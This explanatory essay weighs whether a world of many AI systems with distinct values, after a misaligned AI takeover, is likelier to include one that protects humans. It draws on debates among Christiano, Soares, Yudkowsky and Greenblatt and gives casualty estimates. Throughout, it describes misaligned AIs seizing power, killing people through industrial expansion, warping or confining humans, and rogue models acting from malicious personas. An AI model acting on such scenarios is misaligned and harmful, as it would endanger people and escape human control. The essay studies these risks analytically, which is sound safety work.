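# Whether many distinct AI value systems make it likelier that some protect humans

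## The argument that more AI systems make a protector likelier

One of the oldest worries in AI safety research is that advanced AI systems could permanently take power away from humans. Whether people lived or died would then depend on the aims of the systems in charge, and if there were only one, its aims might not involve people at all. Some writers think losing control to many systems with different aims would be less dangerous, because at least one of them might care about human welfare and be able to protect people, or to revive those who had already died.

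The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein give a simple version of the argument in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. They suppose that each new artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, and in their usage one that also plans strategically and seeks power) has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that it shares those values. If a large population of systems goes on competing and cooperating instead, then by the law of large numbers about a tenth of them will share those values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would prefer the large population, in which those systems would be "our aligned advocates."

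Having many AI systems instead of one lowers the risk that none is friendly to humans, but it does not increase the average amount of power on humanity's side. A ten percent chance of having all the power has the same expected value as a near-certain tenth of it. For example, if each of *n* systems has an independent ten percent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 10 percent for one system, 65 percent for ten and 99.5 percent for fifty. Many systems are therefore the better bet for anyone who could get most of what they want with a small share of the world's power, and this may well be true of people who want to stay alive.

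Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have another reason for preferring a population of AI systems, and it applies even if none of the systems are friendly to humans. Small states often get some of what they want by joining coalitions, and humans might do the same among AI systems that need allies.

They call their judgment tentative, and they worry about war. Systems that fight each other for a long time without a winner could kill humans as bystanders, even if many of the systems were friendly. If lasting conflict were likely enough, they concede, it could be safer to gamble on a single value system. Others rate this danger high. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models from human feedback, argued in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI society as a whole gains almost nothing by growing a few days faster, but that one system at war with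 its peers could gain a great deal, and might strip humans of what they need to live to do so. Christiano thought this the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, adds that the more rogue systems there are, the likelier it is that one of them stands to gain from mass death, for example by starting a pandemic. Soares replied to Christiano that drawn-out fights over resources were unlikely, since a single AI might well gain a decisive advantage early. That would spare humans the long war, but it would also eliminate the variety of systems that made a friendly one likelier.

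### What the argument counts

The argument can work even if no AI system shares humanity's values. A *misaligned* system is one whose aims conflict seriously with what its developers intended. Misaligned systems can differ greatly in how they regard people. A *caring* system gives some weight, however small, to existing humans living and faring well. An *indifferent* system gives human survival no weight either way. A *hostile* system wants humans dead, altered against their will or harmed, as an end in itself. A badly misaligned system could still be caring if it spent nearly all its resources on some project no human would choose but set aside a small share for people.

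The argument depends on the number of distinct *value systems*. An AI's value system is what it would try to bring about if nothing stopped it. A thousand copies of one model share one value system, so they count as one. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* likewise treats copies working toward the same end as pieces of a single AI. Soares wrote it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned of human extinction from AI for two decades.

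In a *single-system outcome* (also called "unipolar" or a "singleton" in the literature), one AI system holds effectively all power. In a *multipolar outcome*, several systems with different values each hold some power. The blog post *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes the multipolar outcome as a more or less stable equilibrium. Stability matters because if one system soon defeats the others, what happens to humans again depends on the values of a single system.

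### Why indifference would be lethal

Soares argues that we can't expect an AI system to leave people alone just because it is indifferent to them. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more energy and material, and Earth's living things contain both. If a system ignored them and instead enclosed the sun to capture its energy, the planet would freeze. Humans who have built one superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person) could also build another, and the first may find it easier to get rid of them than to guard against whatever they build next.

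Christiano thought most of the damage would come from industry growing as fast as it can, which would wreck the climate and kill people incidentally, long before anyone enclosed a star. Greenblatt expects the same, and says AI systems might boil the oceans, take the biosphere apart for energy and materials, or kill people who were slightly in the way. Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if the systems had effectively all power and neither wanted to keep humans alive nor had an outside incentive to do so.

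Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a set of forum notes, doubts that people would die as passive bystanders. Levin thinks they would fight back unless they lost all their power almost at once, and so expects either rather few deaths or extinction. The disagreement is about how people would die and how many, and it gives no reason to think that an indifferent system that has already won would spare anyone.

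Soares compares humans to horses. The number of horses fell sharply when cars replaced them, and those that remain are kept because some people enjoy having them. Soares uses the example to show that a group that is no longer useful depends on others' care to survive. The example also shows that not everyone has to care. Most people never think about horses, which survive because a minority likes them and everyone else respects that minority's land and money.

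### Five premises

For AI systems to do for humans what that minority does for horses, five things have to be true.

1. Each system has some real chance of caring about humans in a usable way, so that people would be glad of the result.
2. One common cause does not decide all these chances together. If every system comes out of much the same training and turns out much the same, fifty systems are no better than one.
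3. Protection is cheap, so that a system which cares only a little would still pay for it, and systems that do not care would have little reason to object.
4. A caring system keeps enough power to obtain the protection. Its *power share*, the fraction of total resources it could hold on to without anyone's agreement, has to be large enough either to shelter humans directly or to buy their safety from the others.
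5. No hostile system or threat undoes it.

The thought experiment in *The Polarity Problem* assumes the first two premises. It stipulates a ten percent chance, but the law of large numbers makes a share close to one tenth likely only if the systems' values vary more or less independently. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein spend most of the paper on a model of attack and defense times, which bears on the fourth premise because it estimates whether a second system would survive the first. The fifth premise poses a difficulty for the whole approach, because each new value system could be an enemy as well as a friend, and an enemy may need less power to kill people than a friend needs to protect them.

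### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a thousand AIs are no help if all thousand "care about slightly different weird ends." They argue that free and healthy people will last in a world of many AIs only if some of the AIs specifically want such people to exist, and keep wanting it as they and their successors change.

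Yudkowsky and Soares allow that if developers knew how to make one AI in ten good, humanity could perhaps make many different AIs, hope that the good ones would strike a deal on its behalf, and end up with a tenth of the universe. This is very nearly the bet that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend. But Yudkowsky and Soares think one in ten is wildly out of reach. Developers today "grow" an AI model by adjusting a huge network until it performs well, rather than writing in its aims line by line. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most ways of caring a little about people would not leave people flourishing. They see the right kind of care as a small and intricate target that nobody is close to hitting one time in ten.

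As an illustration, if each value system independently has a ten percent chance of caring about humans, seven are enough to make it likelier than not that at least one does. If that chance is one in a million, a thousand systems give about a 0.1 percent chance that at least one cares, and even odds would require nearly 700,000 distinct value systems, which is more than anyone expects.

Those who are optimistic that an AI would care about humans may not need many systems. Greenblatt guesses there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, counting motives that come from trade with other powerful beings. If a single system had an 85 percent chance of caring enough, a second independent one would raise the total to about 98 percent, and further ones would add little. The number of systems matters most when the chance that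 each one cares is neither negligible nor high, as with the ten percent in the thought experiment.

So the two sides disagree mainly about the first premise, the chance that any one system cares about humans in a way that could help protect them. Christiano made a similar point in a comment on Soares's essay, writing that once it is clear how little AIs would gain by killing people, whether they care even a tiny amount "is really the crux of the issue." Soares declined to argue the point at length there, but he said that getting an AI to care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem, which is how to give AI systems the aims their developers intend.

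Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for expecting failure also bears on the second premise. They argue that current methods cannot place the right aims in an AI, and this applies to every AI built with those methods. If they are right, all thousand systems would lack the right aims for the same reason, however much their odd aims differed.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* also questions whether there would be many systems for long. It calls it a hard question whether one AI will come to dominate, and suggests that rivals might jointly build a single successor to represent all their goals, or even fuse their minds, to avoid losses from competing. Such a merger need not hurt humans if one of the parties cared about them and got that into the terms. The page raises a stronger objection to the hope that humans could join a coalition in their own right. AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds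 and confirm that a partner will keep a bargain, while humans could neither offer such proof nor check it, and would have little to trade. AIs could respect one another's property and still take humans' property, much as a farmer can take eggs from hens without the neighbors considering him a thief. If so, the comparison with small states fails, and humans in a multipolar outcome would depend on a system that wanted to speak for them.

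### Surviving, faring well and governing

People disagree partly because they have different losses in mind. Some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include wider disasters, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In September 2026, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term and added that most people could die, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). These are separate risks, since the loss of control could happen without the deaths.

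Whether humans survive, whether they fare well and whether they govern the future are separate questions. Horses, for example, have survived and some fare well, but none govern the future. A takeover by misaligned AIs would by definition end human control, but Greenblatt puts the chance that it would cause literal human extinction at around 25 percent and expects it to kill about half of all living people.

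How much the argument matters to a person depends on which of the three they care about most. Soares wrote in a comment on the same essay that a small human future on a spare asteroid, or in some alien zoo, matters little beside the loss of nearly everything else in the universe. Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares doubted that most people would still say so on reflection. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise describe humanity's confinement to a "terrarium" as a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people inside were happy.

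Having many AI systems instead of one could greatly improve humans' chances of survival, because a single system that cares about humans and has a modest share of power might be enough to protect them. Faring well requires more than survival, since an AI could keep humans alive and still edit them to suit its own taste, which is one of the outcomes Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Having more systems doesn't increase humans' average share in governing the future, because a tenth of the power for certain is worth the same as a one-in-ten chance of all of it. Humans would get even that tenth only if the systems holding it were aligned in the full sense and handed it over. A system that gave humans a billionth of its concern might keep all of them alive, but it would still decide everything else itself.

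## What caring about humans would require, and how likely it is

How many AI systems humanity would need depends on how likely each one is to care about humans, which depends on what counts as caring. Paul Christiano proposed a measure to Nate Soares in the comments on Soares's forum post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He defined an agent's kindness as the fraction of its resources it would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. Soares preferred the term "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many unwanted connotations.

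Christiano's definition of kindness covers only weak agents that already exist, so an AI that filled a galaxy with happy new beings but let living people die would not count as kind at all. The definition also concerns what those agents want for themselves. In Christiano's example, someone who merely liked the look of cows might get more pleasure from well-made cow-shaped objects, whereas a kind person wants the actual cows to have what the cows want. Another commenter liked chickens, wished them well and hated factory farming, but would not mind a future without chickens. That person could still be kind in Christiano's sense, as long as they did not kill living chickens to bring that future about.

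Christiano asked whether an AI would care so little whether people lived that it would use them for their atoms. He guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so it might keep people alive if it were willing to give up a billionth of its resources out of kindness. He set aside AIs with spite or other strong wishes incompatible with human survival.

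### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Christiano thinks humans would together spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting whatever weak agents happened to exist. An AI that spent less than a trillionth would be over a million times less kind. Since humans are the only minds of their kind that anyone has observed, Christiano found it strange that anyone could be confident an AI would be so much less kind than they are.

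Part of his reasoning is that a mind with messy preferences is something like an economy of many small drives, and only one drive in a trillion has to be kind for the whole mind to be one-trillionth kind. The more the drives differ, the more separate chances there are that one is kind. If a mind had a trillion equally strong drives, each with an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind drive would be about 63 percent. This is the argument for many AI systems applied inside a single mind, and it also assumes that each drive has a real chance of being kind and that the chances are independent.

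Training would also be unlikely to remove such slight kindness. It tends to remove traits that make an AI perform worse, and a preference that uses a trillionth of a system's effort barely affects its performance.

Christiano thought that whether an AI will kill its creators is a less arbitrary question than whether it will like art. Humans ask about art only because they happen to like it, so they could fairly be accused of expecting to find their own quirks elsewhere. But any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI was going to kill it, whatever else the species was like.

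Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. In Christiano's summary, early humans needed to trade favors, could not keep exact track of favors and kin, lived mostly among allies, and used empathy to predict one another. Because so many accidents were involved, Yudkowsky thinks aliens might turn out kind perhaps one time in twenty, and AIs made by machine learning almost never. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten separate causes each add some kindness, a mind with a different history will probably have a few causes of its own. Variations among many independent causes also tend to cancel out, so humans are less likely to be unusually kind.

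AI models might come to care about people because developers train them to imitate human writing and then reward them for being kind, or for seeming to be. Christiano granted that this training could fail and that the chance of kindness might be 50 percent or somewhat lower, but he rejected a figure near zero. He found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were not very clever, but developers keep training AI models as they get smarter, and a smart model might lose its kindness under continued training. Christiano thought this would happen only if kindness significantly hurt performance on the training tasks.

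Soares's earlier essay *Niceness is unnatural* points to a difference that weakens the comparison with humans. People can often detect someone who wants to make deals without caring about the other side, and such people do less well, so humans benefit from caring in a way that others can verify. Developers can watch what a model does but have much more trouble seeing why it does it, so the rewards they give it will favor real kindness only if that is the easiest way for the model to behave well. Soares allowed that if this kind of caring turned out to be fairly easy to instill, an AI could be good company for humans without sharing their taste in art or humor.

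### A share of resources or a slight preference

An AI would not have a motive to spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky calculates that Earth needs about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light. The same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77.18 just because he would hardly notice it. Christiano could accept all this, since he thinks the AI would have some wish to spare humans. It is less clear how much a weak wish would affect what the AI does when it conflicts with stronger ones.

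A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research argued that an AI that slightly prefers a world with humans might still devote no resources to them. The commenter compared it to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending one percent of the budget on apples. Each time the AI decides how to use some matter or energy, it might likewise prefer to use it for something other than humans.

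Whether a small concern for humans would protect them depends on how the AI's satisfaction grows as it puts more resources into an aim. Suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight of one billionth and its main project the rest. If each extra unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last, it does best by putting everything into the project, so humans get nothing and don't survive. If its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the resources, so that each doubling is worth the same, it does best by giving humans exactly a billionth of the resources, and they survive.

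An AI could also give each human life a fixed value. A reader of the Redwood Research notes imagined one that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it can use. Eight billion people are worth as much to it as eight million stars, so it would give up a solar system to save humanity. But the Milky Way has something like a hundred billion stars. If saving humanity meant losing a galaxy to delay, as the commenter who wrote about peaches supposed, the AI would let people die.

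Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant that the AI would still give up a billionth of its resources after learning how large they were. He considers this natural, and points out that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics suspect that people behave this way because they have a poor feel for the difference between large numbers, which a very capable system would probably not share. Another commenter noted that even an AI that wanted to give humans a share might care just as much about a vast number of other things. It could then decide that the loss to those things from a month's delay would outweigh the value of the humans' share.

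Neither side has shown which structure training tends to produce. So in the argument about many AI systems, a system with some liking for humans may still be useless as a protector, because it must also be willing to give up resources it has other good uses for.

### Which kinds of caring would protect people

Soares's main reply to Christiano was that "helping weak agents get what they want" can mean many things, most of which would be no use to the weak agents. An AI might spend a trillionth of its resources on granting humans' wishes, and only the most careful humans might survive their own requests. Soares also asked whether an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. He accepted that a superintelligence could work out what people would want on reflection, but doubted that it would choose to act on that rather than on what people say they want or what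 their behavior reveals.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* has a longer list of such readings, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as examples, not forecasts. They ask whether each would lead to a wonderful future. The argument from many AI systems requires only that some of them protect humans, and some of the examples meet that lower standard.

An AI that granted every wish without safeguards would protect nobody, because it would grant the first wish for humanity to end. If it separated people so that they could not kill one another and limited each person's wishes, cautious people would live well enough, but many others would ruin their minds or their lives. An AI might instead give humans a small world of their own and grant their cruel wishes along with their kind ones. The species would survive, but the victims of the cruel wishes would hardly be protected.

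An AI that held humanity forever to the values of the 2020s would be much better. People would keep living roughly as they do now, but after thousands of years their wiser descendants would resent rules they had outgrown. Humans would no longer govern themselves, but most people who were afraid of dying would gladly accept the arrangement.

Some of the other examples would keep something alive without protecting people. An AI might let humanity develop but keep steering it toward the AI's own odd tastes, until people had become something their ancestors would have hated. An AI that counted all animals as nearly equal might build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. Or an AI might turn everyone into an *upload*, a mind run as software from a detailed scan of the brain, and leave the uploads alone in a simulated world. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that the first uploads to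 master that world would rule it as dictators until the stars went out. People disagree about whether uploading counts as survival, but few would want to live under that rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that preferences distort one another. Many people want to preserve nature, but they also dislike suffering, so if they had the power they would probably do something about the larvae that eat their way through living animals, or at least supply an anesthetic. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would have other wishes too, and might edit its humans to suit them. This challenges the picture of a mind as a trillion separate drives. If the drives interfere with each other, people cannot rely on a single kind drive to protect them, even if every mind is likely to contain one.

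Many AI systems also have an advantage over one AI with many drives. Inside a single AI, the other drives can reshape a wish for human welfare. If a separate AI holds that wish, other AIs can fight it or bargain with it, but their wishes do not change what it wants for people. The protector would still have other wishes, so the advantage is greatest if at least one system has human welfare among its main aims, rather than only a faint liking for people.

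Another reason for Soares's doubt was that an AI might not spend even a millionth of its resources on something if it prefers a related use for them. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. He guessed that if humanity met a young alien species, people would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than fulfill its desires. So he doubted that humans, Christiano's only example of kindness, are kind in the sense Christiano meant.

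Christiano thought this misdescribed ordinary people, who usually try something else if a creature hates their help. He asked Soares to picture a weak species awaiting the arrival of humans who care about it slightly and have nothing to gain by killing it. One creature thinks the humans may leave them in peace with a trillionth of the universe, while another is sure the humans will remake their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano sided with the first, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually respect their autonomy too. He thought a helper could avoid killing someone without a full account of what they would want on reflection.

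Soares answered that the creatures might never object. If their preferences were not very consistent, they could approve of each step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He observed that many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and that some would commit to them permanently if they had the power.

Christiano has the stronger case on survival. People can say plainly that they do not want to die, and an AI that cares at all about what they want is unlikely to overlook it. Soares's examples are a stronger argument against the hope that people would fare well over centuries if an AI satisfied their requests and nobody checked where the requests were leading. Soares said the exchange had pushed him somewhat toward thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them, and he gave the underlying argument at least one chance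 in a thousand. In a later reply to Greenblatt's notes, he still expected an AI's other preferences to distort any weak preference about humans.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that kindness would survive reflection even if an AI started with some. He argued that a mind that thinks hard about caring for others may find no reason to favor those who exist over better ones that could. He thought it more likely than not that he would come to this view himself. He compared it to the way people stopped caring about the gods in the sky because the idea no longer made sense to them, not because they had become harsher. Greenblatt objected that, on this account, humans who reflected long enough would wipe out humanity to free up resources, even if people wanted to live. He found that implausible. Another commenter argued that an AI with some kindness would avoid changing itself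 in ways that it could predict would horrify it. Habryka agreed that the AI would be content with the result, but expected the rest of us to be horrified.

### Leaving people alone

Respect for the boundaries of existing beings may be an easier target than love of humans. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the same discussion, suggested strict non-interference as a first approximation to kindness. The AI would treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, set aside some resources for it and let it run. It would need to know where the boundary around them lies and which influences may cross it, but it would not need a theory of what humans really want. Nesov thought that an agent which thinks in terms of satisfying preferences will look for ways to intervene, so that no value goes to waste. He expected one that thinks in terms of boundaries to offer people acceptable options and avoid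 manipulating them. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* made a similar point about Soares's aliens, saying that anyone afraid of ruining them could choose not to give them any new powers.

An AI that respected the preferences of existing agents would not edit people, steer their development or scan their brains against their will. Training might also produce this respect more often than love of humans, since it would apply to any existing agent and would not require human tastes. Greenblatt finds it reasonably plausible that AIs would respect the actual preferences of existing intelligent agents. In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, he said that AIs could well acquire a little of this respect even if developers did only as much alignment work as was commercially expedient. A critic asked whether alignment should then be fairly easy, since developers would only have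 to strengthen a preference the AI already had. It may not be, because a preference that controls a billionth of an AI's resources could be very hard to find, let alone strengthen.

Non-interference would not be enough. An AI could avoid touching anyone and still boil the oceans or block out the sun. It would have to preserve an environment that people can live in. That means giving something up, so the AI needs a motive to do it. Leaving people alone also doesn't protect them from each other, as in the dictatorship of the uploads, which arises in a world where the AI never interferes.

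### How slightly wrong values can lead to the worst outcome

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematically how much harm a small error in an AI's values can do. In its model, each possible state of the world has a value to humans, given by a function *f*, and a value to the AI, given by a function *g*. Training cannot make *g* identical to *f*, but it can guarantee that the two are close in some specified sense. Any *g* that meets the guarantee is a *proxy* for *f*. The AI then optimizes the world for *g*, and as its power grows without limit, the world almost certainly ends up in a state where *g* is close to its maximum. A proxy is *catastrophic* if this process drives the expected value of *f* to its minimum, whatever the starting point and the method of optimization.

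In the simplest version there are *N* states, all values lie between 0 and 1, and training ensures that *f* and *g* differ on at most a fraction β of the states. If humans regard no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever β is at least 1/*N*. A single disagreement is enough if the AI gives the top score to the state that humans value least. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction that has two switches. Humans value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. An AI that agrees with humans about the first three settings but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash.

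There is more room for error if humans regard some states as perfect. If *K* states have the value 1, and humans distinguish at least three levels of value, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all *K* of them and at least one other state, so β must be at least (*K* + 1)/*N*. But if the states vary continuously, no guarantee of this kind rules out a catastrophic proxy. No matter how rare training makes large disagreements between *f* and *g*, *g* can still have a very narrow spike at the state humans like least.

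The last version comes closest to an AI that cares about the right things in the wrong proportions. Human value and the AI's value both rise with the same attributes of the world, such as happiness, but the AI trades them off differently. The AI will therefore choose a state on the frontier, where one attribute can improve only if another gets worse. Some AI of this kind will leave human value at or below a given level exactly when the frontier contains a state that bad. For example, a restaurant AI that wants both more meals and happier customers could serve as many cheap meals as possible and give up customer happiness altogether. The worst possible outcome for humans can result only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape.

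These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when training meets a strong guarantee. It would be strange for training to produce a value function that agrees with humans everywhere except for one spike at the worst possible state. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each value function, which the model doesn't specify.

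The model's AI optimizes the whole world, while Christiano asks about an AI that sets aside a tiny share for people. But an AI that cares slightly may still optimize hard within that share, and a smaller share doesn't make its mistakes about what people want any smaller. If its idea of human welfare leaves out freedom, it could provide for people efficiently while keeping them confined.

The version with attributes is more encouraging about bare survival. If everything the AI wants for humans, such as happiness or freedom, requires them to be alive, then every state on its frontier that it considers any good includes living people. The wrong trade-offs would then lower their quality of life but wouldn't kill them.

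Cross and colleagues recommend AI designs that optimize less hard, such as quantilizers, which choose from the best few percent of actions instead of always taking the best one. Their model has only one optimizer, so their theorems do not cover the case where several AIs with different values would have to agree on what to do with Earth. In that case, none of the AIs could push the world all the way to the state it most prefers.

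### Published estimates

The most detailed estimates are in Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research, and they all assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered a lot to them. They might be in an industrial race in which none of them could slow down without losing ground. Or they might neglect something so minor, as large organizations often do. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt also gives about a 30 percent chance of a large motive, above one part in a thousand, which would probably overcome these obstacles.

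After some further adjustments, Greenblatt put the chance of human extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent. The takeover itself adds about 5 points and active wishes to harm people add about 4, for a total of around 25 percent. If humanity avoids extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die, so expected deaths come to about half of everyone alive.

Greenblatt later attributed roughly 40 percent of the case for the small motive to the AIs' own preferences and 60 percent to trade with other powerful beings. He estimated a 35 percent chance, roughly, that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He estimated about a 75 percent chance that trade would lead them to spend that much, provided that AIs care about this sort of trade and nobody pays more for a different outcome. He also raised his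 estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25 percent to perhaps 35 percent.

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, which is close to Greenblatt's figure. The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that people will survive, but without power, if AIs endorse human welfare even slightly, and that the remaining risk of extinction lies in the transition period.

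Others are much more doubtful. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought there was at most about a 25 percent chance that AIs would spare people out of niceness, given how many forms niceness could take. The reader who imagined an AI with a fixed price for each human life put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent, including caring that comes from trade. That reader gave only about a 1 percent chance that such caring would come from preferences formed in training, reasoning that if developers could make an AI care about people in a way that survived superintelligence, they would probably have prevented the takeover.

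Levin gives another reason to expect that either few people or nearly everyone would die. An AI that killed billions and spared the rest would have to care enough about people to take power without killing everyone, but too little to mind the deaths its industry caused. Levin compares this to fatal airliner accidents, of which roughly half kill everyone on board and only a few kill a third or a half. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh the cost of keeping humans alive, because current models that defy people often seem to have lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona. If a rogue AI acts from such a persona, a small, stable preference for human welfare may do little to protect people.

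| Who | Estimate of | Assuming | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Human extinction | Takeover | about 25% |
| Greenblatt | Expected share of people killed | Takeover | about 50% |
| Christiano | Chance that billions die | Takeover | about 50% |
| Levin | Expected share of people killed | Takeover | about 89% |
| Levin | Extinction, or a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo | Nothing about takeover | 29% |
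| Levin | Between 1% and 99% of people killed | Nothing about takeover | 8% |
| Levin | Fewer than 1% of people killed | Nothing about takeover | 63% |

The definitions also differ. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them into extremely different people without their informed consent, or uploads them when they would object on reflection. His extinction figure therefore includes some of the outcomes Soares describes, in which an AI keeps humans but warps them. The figure excludes people who survive without any power.

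None of these estimates rises with the number of AI systems. Where Greenblatt considers several AIs, they mostly make things worse, because fast industrial expansion will go ahead if even some of them want it and the others neither stop them nor reach an agreement. A single system could be enough to endanger people if it is ambitious, or to protect them if it cares about them.

If the systems' chances of caring were independent, Greenblatt's 35 percent for AIs that themselves care would mean an 82 percent chance that at least one of four distinct value systems did. With the skeptical reader's 1 percent for preferences from training, four systems would give about 4 percent, and reaching even odds would take 69. Variety could therefore add a good deal even on the optimists' estimates of the AIs' own caring. Section 1's 85 percent leaves less room for improvement, but most of that figure came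 from trade, and the same outside buyers might deal with every AI on Earth or with none.

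## Whether AI systems' values differ independently

Suppose each of *n* AI systems has the same chance *p* of caring about humans, independently of the others. The chance that none cares is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 percent, the chance that at least one cares is about 40 percent with ten systems and 92 percent with fifty.

The formula gives the wrong answer if the systems could all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that no system built with present training methods can care about humans, and a 10 percent chance that each system has a 50 percent chance of caring. Any one system still has a 5 percent chance of caring (half of 10 percent). But ten systems have only about a 10 percent chance of including one that cares, and adding more systems cannot raise that chance above 10 percent.

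| Number of systems | At least one cares, independent chances | At least one cares, common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 40.1% | just under 10% |
| 50 | 92.3% | just under 10% |

Whether the systems' chances of caring about humans are independent or depend on a common cause, an average of half a system in every ten cares. If the chances are independent, the caring systems are spread across many possible futures, with few in any one. With a common cause, they are all in the one future in ten where training works. About five of the ten systems would care in that future, although one might be enough to protect humans, and none would care in the other nine futures.

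### Doubt about the training method

People who give an AI a 5 percent chance of caring about humans may be doubting that current training can produce such an AI at all, rather than predicting that one AI in twenty will turn out that way. Someone could have the same sort of doubt about keys cut from one template. If the template is wrong, none of the keys will open the door, however many are cut. Likewise, when developers all use much the same training, building more systems helps only if that training can produce an AI that cares about humans.

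Evidence also affects the two kinds of doubt differently. In the example with a common cause, finding that one system cared would raise the chance that the next one does from 5 percent to 50 percent. Finding instead that the first ten did not care would lower the chance for the eleventh to about one in 18,000. If the chances were independent, the next system's chance would stay at 5 percent in either case.

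Disagreement among forecasters has the same effect. Greenblatt guessed there was a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough without any outside incentive, and a skeptical reader of the Redwood Research notes put it at about 1 percent. Whichever estimate is right applies to all ten systems, so the chance that at least one cares is 99 percent if Greenblatt is right and 10 percent if the skeptic is. If each is equally likely to be right, the average is about 54 percent. Averaging the two estimates first, to 18 percent, and putting that into the formula would give 86 percent.

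Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do similar arithmetic for safeguards on a single AI. If ten safeguards each fail a tenth of the time, independently, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, all ten will fail a tenth of the time. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities past the level at which a technique works, and developers' refusal to accept the extra cost or weaker performance that safety may require. Either condition could affect rival companies at the same time. If one company trained its model on ratings from people and another on ratings from an AI that follows written principles, the same jump in capabilities could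 defeat both methods.

A shared cause can also favor humans. If current training methods instill some concern for people almost automatically, nearly every system will have it, and adding a second or tenth system will again do very little to raise the chance that at least one protects humans.

Having many AI systems makes it likelier that some protect humans only if the systems differ in whether they care about humans. Other differences, like those among Yudkowsky and Soares's thousand AIs, don't help. Two systems could also agree about almost everything while only one had the faint concern that would save people. Studies of current models mostly measure how alike they are in general, so they are indirect evidence about whether the models differ in their concern for humans.

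### What counts as a distinct value system

Exact copies of a model count as one value system. A fine-tuned variant is a copy that someone has trained a little further, for instance to work as a legal assistant. It keeps most of what the original learned, so the two should usually count as one system as well, unless the extra training changed the variant's aims, on purpose or by accident.

It is harder to say whether successive versions of a model differ independently. They come from one company and probably share much of their data and many of their methods, yet behavior can change so much between versions that a model is less like its own successor than like a competitor's model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player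 gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Over several generations, OpenAI's smaller models went from cooperating 50.3 percent of the time to 1.5 percent, while Google's went from 8.3 percent to 56.8 percent.

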